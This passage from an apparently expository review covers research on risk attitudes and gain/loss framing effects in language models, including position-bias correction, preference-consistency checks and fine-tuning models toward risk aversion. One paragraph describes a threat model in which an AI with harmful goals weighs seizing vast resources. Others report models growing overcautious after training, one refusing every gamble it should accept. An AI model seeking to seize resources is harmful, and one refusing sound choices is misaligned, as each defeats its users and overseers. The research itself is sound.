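| Constant relative, slightly averse (*θ* = 0.71) | $144 | $1,439 |
| Constant relative, moderately averse (*θ* = 1) | $141 | $1,414 |
| Constant relative, risk-seeking (*θ* = −5) | $179 | $1,786 |
| Constant absolute (*α* = 0.01) | $138 | $1,069 |

A researcher can fit any of these functions to any set of choices, even choices that follow no such function. To check for such cases, Wang and colleagues fitted a wide range of functions to six models' lottery choices and tested the predictions on new lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of choices by the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but only 60% of those by a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, where guessing would get about half right. A risk parameter for the DeepSeek model would look as precise as any other but describe very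 little of its behavior.

### Correcting for the position of an option

To remove position bias, Buchanan and Foster presented every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped between A and B. Suppose the log-odds for answering "A" are 1.4 when the safer portfolio is option A, and 0.6 after the swap. The position effect pushes the model towards "A" both times. A preference for the safer portfolio pushes it towards "A" the first time and towards "B" the second. Half the sum therefore gives the position effect, and half the difference gives the preference:

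position effect = ½(1.4 + 0.6) = 1.0

preference for the safer portfolio = ½(1.4 − 0.6) = 0.4

In this example, the model answers "A" 80% of the time in the original layout and 65% of the time after the swap. An evaluator who ran only the original layout would conclude that the model chooses the safer portfolio 80% of the time, but the corrected figure is 60%. With greedy decoding, the model would answer "A" both times, choosing the safer portfolio in the original layout and the riskier one after the swap. The same arithmetic is used to separate a trait from response bias with forward- and reverse-keyed items.

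An evaluator has to swap the options in every menu, because the position effect differs between menus. Qwen 3 8B favoured "A" by 0.30 on average on the main set of menus, but favoured "B" by 0.99 on randomly chosen menus. Measuring the effect on one set and subtracting it from the other set's estimates would have made those estimates worse.

### Six checks for a stable preference

Before interpreting *β*, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the models' choices behave like preferences. They scored each check from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. All but the first two checks use position-corrected answers.

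| Check | What a consistent chooser does | Range across twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
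| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both counts, and they rarely chose in circles. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the minimum, which overlooks that model.)

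The models did much worse on features that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each chose the same letter almost every time. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a score equivalent to a 58–42 split.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two, by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 (a score of 0.122) and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.920). Part of this difference reflects decisiveness. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of one model to have the same *β* but different values of *κ*, the score fell from 0.95 at *κ* = 1 to 0.50 at *κ* = 4. Gemma 4 has the highest *κ* of the twelve models, so some of its poor score probably comes from a general tendency to react strongly.

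### Why the order can be stable when the strength is not

A model can rank portfolios reliably even if the strength of its preferences keeps changing. If an irrelevant change shifts the odds against the preferred portfolio by a factor of 15, the log-odds of choosing it fall by 2.7. Log-odds of 6.1 would fall to 3.4, and the model would still choose that portfolio 97% of the time. Log-odds of 1.8 would fall to −0.9, and the probability of choosing it would drop from 86% to 29%.

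Those starting points are realistic. Across the seven open-weight models, the average size of the corrected log-odds was 6.1 when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 4.2 when a higher return came with more risk, and 1.8 when the two portfolios had equal estimated value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model gave the same letter before and after the swap, which means that position determined the choice. This happened in none of the 1,260 pairs with a clearly better portfolio, 14% of the pairs that required a trade-off, and 42% of the pairs with equal value.

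The paper's own 14% figure contradicts its further claim that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequences. Trade-offs between risk and return are the choices that reveal a risk attitude, and position determined one in five of them for Qwen 3 8B. The models' perfect scores for choosing a clearly better portfolio suggest that they are competent, but don't reveal their risk attitudes, because cautious and bold models would both make those choices.

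### Small changes in wording

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the open-weight models with two other prompts. One gave the same figures in a compact table-like format, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". Neither changed the portfolios or described them as gains or losses.

| Model | *β*, original wording | *β*, compact format | *β*, neutral synonyms |
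|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse model under the original wording, the least risk-averse in the compact format and the most risk-averse with neutral synonyms. The original wording's ranking of the models has a rank correlation of 0.57 with the neutral-synonym ranking and 0.14 with the compact-format ranking. The correlation between the two alternatives is about zero. Seven models are too few to measure these correlations well, but the results don't support the idea that the original ranking reflects a trait.

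The standard errors are all 0.0004 or less, but they measure only how precisely the choices determine *β* under one wording and don't include the variation between wordings. The choice of portfolios matters much less than the wording. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their carefully selected menus with random ones, the ranking stayed the same except that the two Qwen models, which were nearly tied, switched places.

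In the study, asking four small open-weight models to reason before answering did not solve the problem. Position bias became several times larger in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. The estimated *β* fell by almost half in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two.

### Newer models on a simple lottery

More recent models are far less sensitive to presentation, at least on easy problems. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They ran each choice 50 times and calculated the certainty equivalent from the point where a model switched to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie scores about 9.5 rather than 10, because the offers go up in whole tokens.

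The table shows how many tokens the certainty equivalent moved when the presentation changed. The repeats column gives a standard deviation. The rewordings column covers 37 versions of the prompt with the same information, but leaves out the most variable fifth of the results.

| Model | Repeats | Option order | Offers shown together or separately | Answer format | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
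| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Presentation hardly affects the other three.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be calculating the expected value of each option and choosing the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. This is a simpler explanation than firm risk attitudes. OpenAI's models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same period. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Earlier models also came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier, for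 example by asking for written reasoning.

Always choosing the higher expected value would count as a risk attitude if it carried over to other choices, but it does so only partly. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% to about 15% below, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. At the top of the range, Sonnet would take about $7.6 million for certain over a gamble worth $10 million on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

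Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise is sensible for many users, and people do it too. But a model that does this has no single risk premium, even if it gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. A fund manager who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

### Do different methods agree?

The broadest claim that models have stable risk attitudes comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They tested 50 models with five methods, repeating each task 100 times per model:

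- A direct question asks whether the model is risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- A rating from 0 to 10 gives its willingness to take risks.
- An investment task offers $10, any part of which the model can bet with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much.
- A menu offers six gambles, from a certain $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70.
- A realistic scenario asks it to divide money between investments.

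They conclude that each model has a "risk persona" that stays consistent across tasks and amounts of money. Models from the same developer could still differ greatly.

The tasks do not all measure the same range of attitudes. In the investment task, each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars on average, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking models should both bet everything. The menu of six gambles can partly separate them because its two riskiest options have the same expected value, $36. A risk-seeking model would choose the one with the wider spread, while a risk-neutral model could choose either.

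Evidence of a stable persona requires repeatable answers and, as with questionnaires, agreement between methods that a shared bias could not produce. An earlier version of *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) provides some evidence of such agreement. Among 30 models, those that described themselves as more risk-loving also invested more of their $10 in an asset that was equally likely to double or lose the money. The relationship held when the amounts were 10 and 50 times larger.

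This is evidence of convergent validity, though a statistically significant relationship can still be weak. A shared bias could more easily explain agreement between other measures. Higher numbers indicate more risk taking on both the 0-to-10 rating and the investment task, so a model that tends to give high numbers would look risk-seeking on both. The direct question avoids this problem because its answers are words, and in the 2025 version Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the order of the three categories. In their sample prompt for the six gambles, however, the options run from A, the safest, to F, the riskiest. Unless a study shuffles these options too, a model biased towards answering "A" would look cautious.

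The 2024 and 2025 results may be compatible with Buchanan and Foster's. When 50 models range from investing nothing to investing everything, broad differences can remain detectable despite considerable distortion. Buchanan and Foster's models were all moderately risk-averse, and small distortions are enough to change the order of models that are so similar.

### Caution after alignment training

Ouyang and colleagues also found that models with better safety and ethics ratings tended to be more cautious. To see whether one causes the other, they fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. In the 2024 version, the original Mistral 7B mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98% of its answers were risk-averse. In the 2025 version, they extended the experiment to five models, including GPT-4o, and estimated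 that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk taking by 2% to 8%. The models stayed more cautious even when prompted to love risk.

The effect also appeared outside the risk tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had versions of Mistral read transcripts of earnings calls and predict whether the companies would increase investment. The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after harmlessness training and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution. But the last model's scores were almost all neutral and no longer predicted investment on their own, so it may have become worse at the task rather than more cautious.

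Alignment training does not always have this result. Developers also train commercial models to be harmless, helpful and honest, but most of those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested in 2026 were close to risk-neutral when the stakes were low. The content of the training examples probably matters more than the amount of alignment training.

### Does a trained risk attitude transfer?

Training a model to choose differently in lotteries is a stricter test of whether lotteries measure a general risk attitude. If its other risky choices also change, the two kinds of choice plausibly have something in common; otherwise, the model has learned only about lotteries.

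Training works very well on familiar problems. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a *β* of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 on held-out portfolios. They describe both estimates as within the margin of error. Each is in fact more than three standard errors from its target, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. The training also penalised position bias, and the models then treated identical portfolios almost equally. So the method recovers a known risk attitude when the model has one, at least on the same kind of question.

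Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of question carries over to another. They trained models on pairs of lottery options, rewarding the choice with the higher value under a particular utility function. The better of their two training methods was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The trained models' choices matched the utility function on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, instead of training the model, did not work.

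Some of the trained models then answered the DOSPERT questionnaire. The model with the risk-seeking target (*θ* = −5) gave the highest ratings for financial risk taking and also rated risks as less serious. Its answers on ethical, health, recreational and social risks changed much less. The training thus affected answers outside the lottery format, but mostly those about finance, as one would expect if the models had learned more about money than about risk in general.

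Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned with small stakes generalizes to larger ones. They see this as a safety question because an AI system with harmful goals might choose a modest reward for cooperating over a small chance of seizing vast resources, but only if it is risk-averse. Developers can train only with small rewards, so the risk aversion has to carry over to enormous ones.

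The training target was constant absolute risk aversion with *α* = 0.01 per dollar, which is extreme at high stakes. One test question offers a choice between an 86% chance of $28,000 and a 78% chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. The expected values are $14,280 and $678,800, but an agent with the target risk attitude would choose the first option because a loss is less likely.

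Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on stakes as much as 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option in about 2% of the highest-stakes questions. Afterwards, the rate depended on the method:

| Training method | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |
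| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with some tied options | 70% |

The effect also appeared in four other models. This is a lot of transfer across stakes, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still too little for a safety measure. But the training and test questions had the same format, so the models may have learned how to answer that type of question.

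*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) varied the format of the questions. In some, the decision was part of a longer piece of work or required a tool call. Others replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the list of options and asked the model to divide a budget. Lottery-trained versions of two newer Qwen models made the target choice only 46% to 57% of the time. When there was no list of options, lottery-trained models often still answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble.

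Dhoot and colleagues compared this with training on a written description of a risk-averse character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained the model to respond without the description in the way a copy of it responded with the description in its prompt. The training used open-ended situations and no lottery menus with stated probabilities. On the changed formats, the two Qwen models trained this way made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time. These figures are for the best of twelve descriptions, so they overstate the method's typical performance, but the difference between the two methods is large.

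Character training had no advantage on the two Gemma models, where lottery training did as well or better. Whether a model learns an attitude or a format therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the training data. On Gemma, character training transferred strongly to gambles over computing time, but only weakly to gambles over lives saved or another person's money. The larger Gemma model became too cautious. On questions close to the point of indifference, which test for the right amount of risk aversion, it refused every gamble it should have accepted.

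## Rewording risky choices as gains or losses

Most of the lotteries and portfolios that researchers give to models offer something to win. But people can describe many decisions in terms of either possible gains or possible losses. For example, saying that 90% of patients survive an operation describes the same risk as saying that 10% die. A model with a stable risk attitude should make the same choice under both descriptions.

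### The 600-lives problem

A disease threatens 600 people, and a health official has to choose between two programmes. The first will save 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Under the first, 400 people will die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do.

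Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published this problem in 1981. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of people chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, but only 22% did when it was about deaths.

Suppose an official cares only about how many people survive, and *u*(*x*) is the value of *x* survivors. In both versions, the official compares *u*(200) with ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0). If *u*(*x*) = √*x*, the certain option is worth 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, so the official takes the certain option both times. If *u*(*x*) = *x*², the figures are 40,000 and 120,000, and the official gambles both times. Either choice is reasonable, but switching when the wording changes is unreasonable unless the official is indifferent between the options.

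Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point rather than final outcomes. Suppose a gain of *x* lives is worth √*x* and a loss of *x* lives is worth −√*x*. When the options are worded as lives saved, the certain option is again worth 14.1 and the gamble 8.2. When they are worded as deaths, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −⅔√600 ≈ −16.3, so the same formula now favors the gamble.

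All this assumes that readers take the two versions to mean the same thing, but they could read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200 people are saved." *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel in which the framing effect largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for how people read such numbers.

### How to isolate the wording

The most careful test of this kind on language models is Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026). They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units at risk. They worded the outcomes of a disease outbreak and a threatened reserve fund as gains, and those of a storm and a wildfire as losses.

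Those four scenarios alone could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject matter. Suppose a model picked the safe option 90% of the time for lives and money and 60% of the time for equipment and forests, however the options were worded. It would still show a 30-point "framing effect". Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario with the opposite wording. For this hypothetical model, the mirrored set would give a gap of −30 points, which would cancel out the first gap.

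Each original scenario also had two paraphrases, which kept the numbers and the gain or loss framing but changed the sentences. Every run was a new conversation, with the safe option randomly assigned to A or B. Each model answered each version 30 times under each condition, which gave 11,519 usable choices.

The wording gap is a model's rate of safe choices under gain wording minus its rate under loss wording, in percentage points. Chandramouli and Gernand set 10 points as the smallest gap that matters in practice. They counted a model as within the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its gap lay between −10 and +10. GPT-4o's gap of 6 points in one condition did not qualify, because its interval reached 11.6. Under this rule, failing to find an effect in a small or noisy study does not count as evidence of stability. They set the rule after a first batch of 360 runs and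 before the other 11,159.

### Six models, with and without more information

In the basic condition, models read a scenario and chose. In the other conditions, they could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". The table gives the main comparison, which weights each topic equally in both wordings.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain wording | Safe choices without cards, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
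|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models gambled much more under loss wording than under gain wording. The top four were within 3 points of one another under gain wording but ranged from 28% to 70% under loss wording, so a test that used only gain wording would have made them look about equally cautious.

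The gaps were smaller with cards in 17 of 18 cases, but only the gaps for GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards were within the threshold. Chandramouli and Gernand give two reasons to doubt that the smaller gaps show that information makes models less sensitive to wording.

The prompt format changed between zero and two cards. Without cards, a model answered in a single turn, whereas with cards it first chose which to open and then answered in a second turn. The extra turn may explain some of the drop. Between two and four cards the format stayed the same, and the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o mini.

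The cards also favoured the safe option. Most of the details they added, such as delays or unknown side effects, counted against the gamble, and models nearly always opened "Worst case" when they could open three or four cards. A model that reads more arguments for the safe option will choose it more often under both wordings. Since it already chooses the safe option almost every time under gain wording, most of the increase will come under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings therefore has to shrink, even if the model is as sensitive to wording as before.

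The cards may have made Gemini 2.5 Flash more cautious without making it any less sensitive to framing. In a regression that accounted for topic and version, loss wording lowered its log-odds of a safe choice by 2.1 both without cards and with four cards, though the second estimate is imprecise. A shift of that size lowers a model's share of safe choices by 38 points if it starts at 90% (to 52%), but by only 7 points if it starts at 99% (to 92%).

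### What the mirrored versions and paraphrases changed

On the original four scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of at most 2 points once they could open cards. On the mirrored versions, their gaps with two cards were 22 and 29 points, so the original scenarios alone would have made both models look unaffected by framing. Nearly all of the difference came from the outbreak scenario worded as 400 certain deaths. The models may have been reacting to a famous problem in their training data or to the explicit mention of death.

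Paraphrasing also changed the framing gap. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the original wording and the two paraphrases, depending on the model. With cards, it varied by 12 points or less in four models, by up to 20 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 35 to 48 in GPT-4o mini. Sampling noise explains differences of a few points, but not of 50. A framing gap measured with one set of sentences therefore depends partly on their exact wording.

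The method of averaging also affected whether models fell within the threshold. When Chandramouli and Gernand pooled all versions, which gave the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones, GPT-4.1 was within the threshold with two or more cards and GPT-4o with three or more.

### The students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards, one at a time. By the published counts, students chose the safe option in 67% of gain-worded decisions and 56% of loss-worded ones. When students had opened at most one card, the figures were 69% and 49%, a gap of 19 points. There was no clear gap when they had opened two or more.

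These results cannot show that information protects people from framing, because the students saw no mirrored versions, so wording and topic changed together, and the loss scenarios always came last. Students also opened fewer cards in the loss scenarios, possibly because they were tired. For the same reasons, the students' 19 points are not directly comparable with the models' 27 to 79.

### Acting out a famous experiment

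A model's training data probably include many descriptions of the 600-lives problem and its usual result, so a model might reproduce the result because it recognises the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model nearly always chose the safe option, and the gap between the gain and loss wordings was 2 points. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap was 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one with no medical content.

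The larger gap on invented content suggests that the model was not just repeating a memorised answer. It may have learned how participants in a framing experiment are supposed to behave. Adding a sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, to −32 and −46 points. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much, but the difference between 2 and 62 is large enough to take seriously.

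Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts described the models as participants in a decision-making study but did not mention framing. That description may have enlarged the gaps. An evaluator could check by presenting the same choices as ordinary requests for help.

### Do reasoning models avoid the effect?

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, none of which is a current flagship. They switched off Gemini's thinking step, so all six models answered without reasoning first. They cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, as evidence that reasoning models behave differently.

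Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of options, worded as winning or losing. The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlation with that agent was below 0.5 for conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. No leading model's choices closely resembled people's, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

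The study also estimated how strongly choices depended on the payoffs, on a scale from 0.01 to 1,000. GPT-5.1 scored 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses. GPT-4.1 scored 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses were close to random. The human sample scored 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, but the pooled choices of people who disagree would look random even if each person had firm views.

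Ge and colleagues conclude that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models are not and people are much closer to the reasoning models. But their test differs from the 600-lives problem in an important way. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of one outcome. Their consistency measure counts a chooser as fully consistent if it picks an option under gains exactly as often as it rejects that option under losses. Here is how three imaginary choosers would score on one of the pairs, an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500:

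| Chooser | Choice when winning | Choice when losing | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | Gamble | Certain amount | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Certain amount | Certain amount | 0 |
| Cautious with gains, bold with losses | Certain amount | Gamble | 1 |

A chooser whose aversion to risk never changes gets the lowest possible score, while the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in people gets the highest. This may partly explain why people looked so consistent. The finding that reasoning models usually choose the higher expected payoff still stands. The comparison of related models supports it, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved like a payoff maximiser and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same size did not.

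But choosing the higher expected payoff does not settle the 600-lives problem, because both options save 200 people on average. A model has to choose on some other basis, which could be the wording.

### Military and civilian scenarios

Payne tested models on ties of this kind in August 2025. Each scenario offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth 0.5 points on average. The points stood for whatever was at stake, such as territory or market share. The five models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking, and each answered 25 times per version. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for riskiness and measured the effect as the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. A positive effect means more risk taking when facing losses, and the maximum is 2.

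| Scenario | Average effect over five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In Payne's results, the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the scenario. The two military crises produced more of the usual effect than the merger or the career change, but the largest effect by far came from sport, and in the career scenario every model took fewer risks when facing losses. The abstract describes the effects as far larger in military settings than in civilian ones, which is a poor summary of these results.

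The gain and loss versions also described different circumstances. In the sports scenario, the game is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who plays safe in a tied game and attacks when far behind is responding sensibly to the score, and GPT-4o gave the deficit as its reason for attacking. In the career scenario, one version describes an industry in decline and the other describes growing new fields. These results show that models adapt their risk taking to circumstances, but they cannot show how much of the change comes from wording alone.

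Thinking did not clearly reduce the framing effect. Claude Sonnet 4's effect in the border dispute was +0.64 without thinking and +0.56 with it. Payne reports that o3 correctly calculated the expected values in about 85% of its military answers but still took more risks in the loss versions of the border and maritime crises. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' results, because calculating expected values doesn't settle the choice when the options' values are equal.

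When Payne rewrote the problems in mathematical notation, the effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 almost always answered that they were indifferent, and when they had to choose, they took the certain option every time in both versions. That option was labelled first in the notation, so the models may have been breaking ties by taking the first option rather than avoiding risk.

### Newer models giving advice

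*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models. The prompts asked for advice on an action, such as investing in a friend's startup or starting a treatment. One version of a prompt might give a 60% chance that the action would lead to a good outcome, and another a 40% chance that it would not. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

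Across 240 scenarios and seven models, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

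Zhang and colleagues also tested how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, using three of the models and more conversational prompts. Answers to identical prompts differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for prompts with opposite wording, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the effect. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the 34.3% to 6.7%, about the same as for identical prompts. Telling the model to ignore the wording and work from the probabilities cut it only to 22.8%.

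Loss wording made these models more cautious in the advice prompts but makes them take more risks in the 600-lives problem, probably because the negative words describe different options. In the 600-lives problem, loss wording presents the safe option as 400 certain deaths. In the advice prompts, it describes only the risky action negatively, not the option of doing nothing.

A model can also react to the wording without changing its choice. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On problems of the 600-lives type, loss wording reduced its safe choices only from 100% to 97% but raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an adapted scenario, it chose the safe option every time, but loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. An evaluator who recorded only choices would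 have missed these opposite shifts.

### The 82-model voting study

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026) is the largest test by number of models. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote by everyone alive between options A and B. In the first wording, A voters survive, and B voters die if fewer than 50% choose B. In the second, B voters die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

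Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, and they are, except that the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. In both, A voters always survive, and B voters survive if B wins. But the first wording states outright that A is safe, while readers of the second have to work it out. Only the second mentions that everyone could survive.

Some models may have missed that A is safe in the second wording. With that wording, models chose B in 25.4% of answers with thinking switched on and 81.1% of answers without it, which fits this explanation. But the two sets of answers came from different mixes of models, so thinking may not be the cause of the difference.

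The best vote also depends on what other people do. Somebody who wants to save as many lives as possible has good reason to choose B only if enough others might choose it too. A wording that draws attention to everyone surviving could lead a model to expect more votes for B, since the other voters presumably read it as well. The model could then change its vote without changing its values or its attitude to risk. So although the study is strong evidence that wording matters, it is weak evidence about risk attitude.

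### What a framing effect does to a risk attitude

Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. Testing it with only one wording would make it look either risk-averse or strongly risk-seeking, depending on the wording used. Repeating that test could give much the same result, which would seem to be evidence of a stable attitude. Averaging the two rates gives 44.5%, which looks close to risk-neutral but is far from the model's behavior under either wording.

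A chooser can therefore be predictable within each frame and still have no single risk attitude. Without cards, all six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models gambled more under loss wording, in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, though two still chose the safe option most of the time. This shift reversed in the advice prompts and in Jev's adapted scenario. The reversals count against treating prospect theory's combination of caution with gains and boldness with losses as a trait in itself, because a trait should keep its direction across tasks.

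GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the safe option more often than not under both wordings, so they usually prefer it on these problems, though the strength of that preference changes with the wording. Newer models may be more consistent, but stable answers on lotteries with prizes are not enough to show it. GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed its answers when researchers reworded a choice between a sure sum and a chance of 20 tokens, but both options were gains. The model might answer differently if the same amounts were described as losses from a starting balance of 20.

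## Rewording value questions and moral dilemmas

Researchers have also reworded survey questions about values and stories about everyday conflicts, which have no expected value to calculate and usually no correct answer. Some conclude that models are about as consistent as people, and others that models' answers are largely noise. The researchers changed different things in the prompt and compared the results with different baselines.

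An evaluator can find out which changes matter by making them one at a time:

1. Run the identical prompt several times to measure repeat disagreement.
2. Change the surface wording, for example by using synonyms or adding an irrelevant detail.
3. Change the order of the options or the form of the answer.
4. Change who tells the story.

The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the original answer. At steps 2 to 4, the evaluator compares this rate with repeat disagreement.

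### Repeats and a control

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, followed the first two steps with 50 clinical dilemmas. In one, doctors must decide whether to keep a very premature baby on a ventilator, as the parents wish. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times at temperature 1. The researchers counted how often later answers differed from the majority answer to the original prompt. When the prompt was identical, 3% of answers differed.

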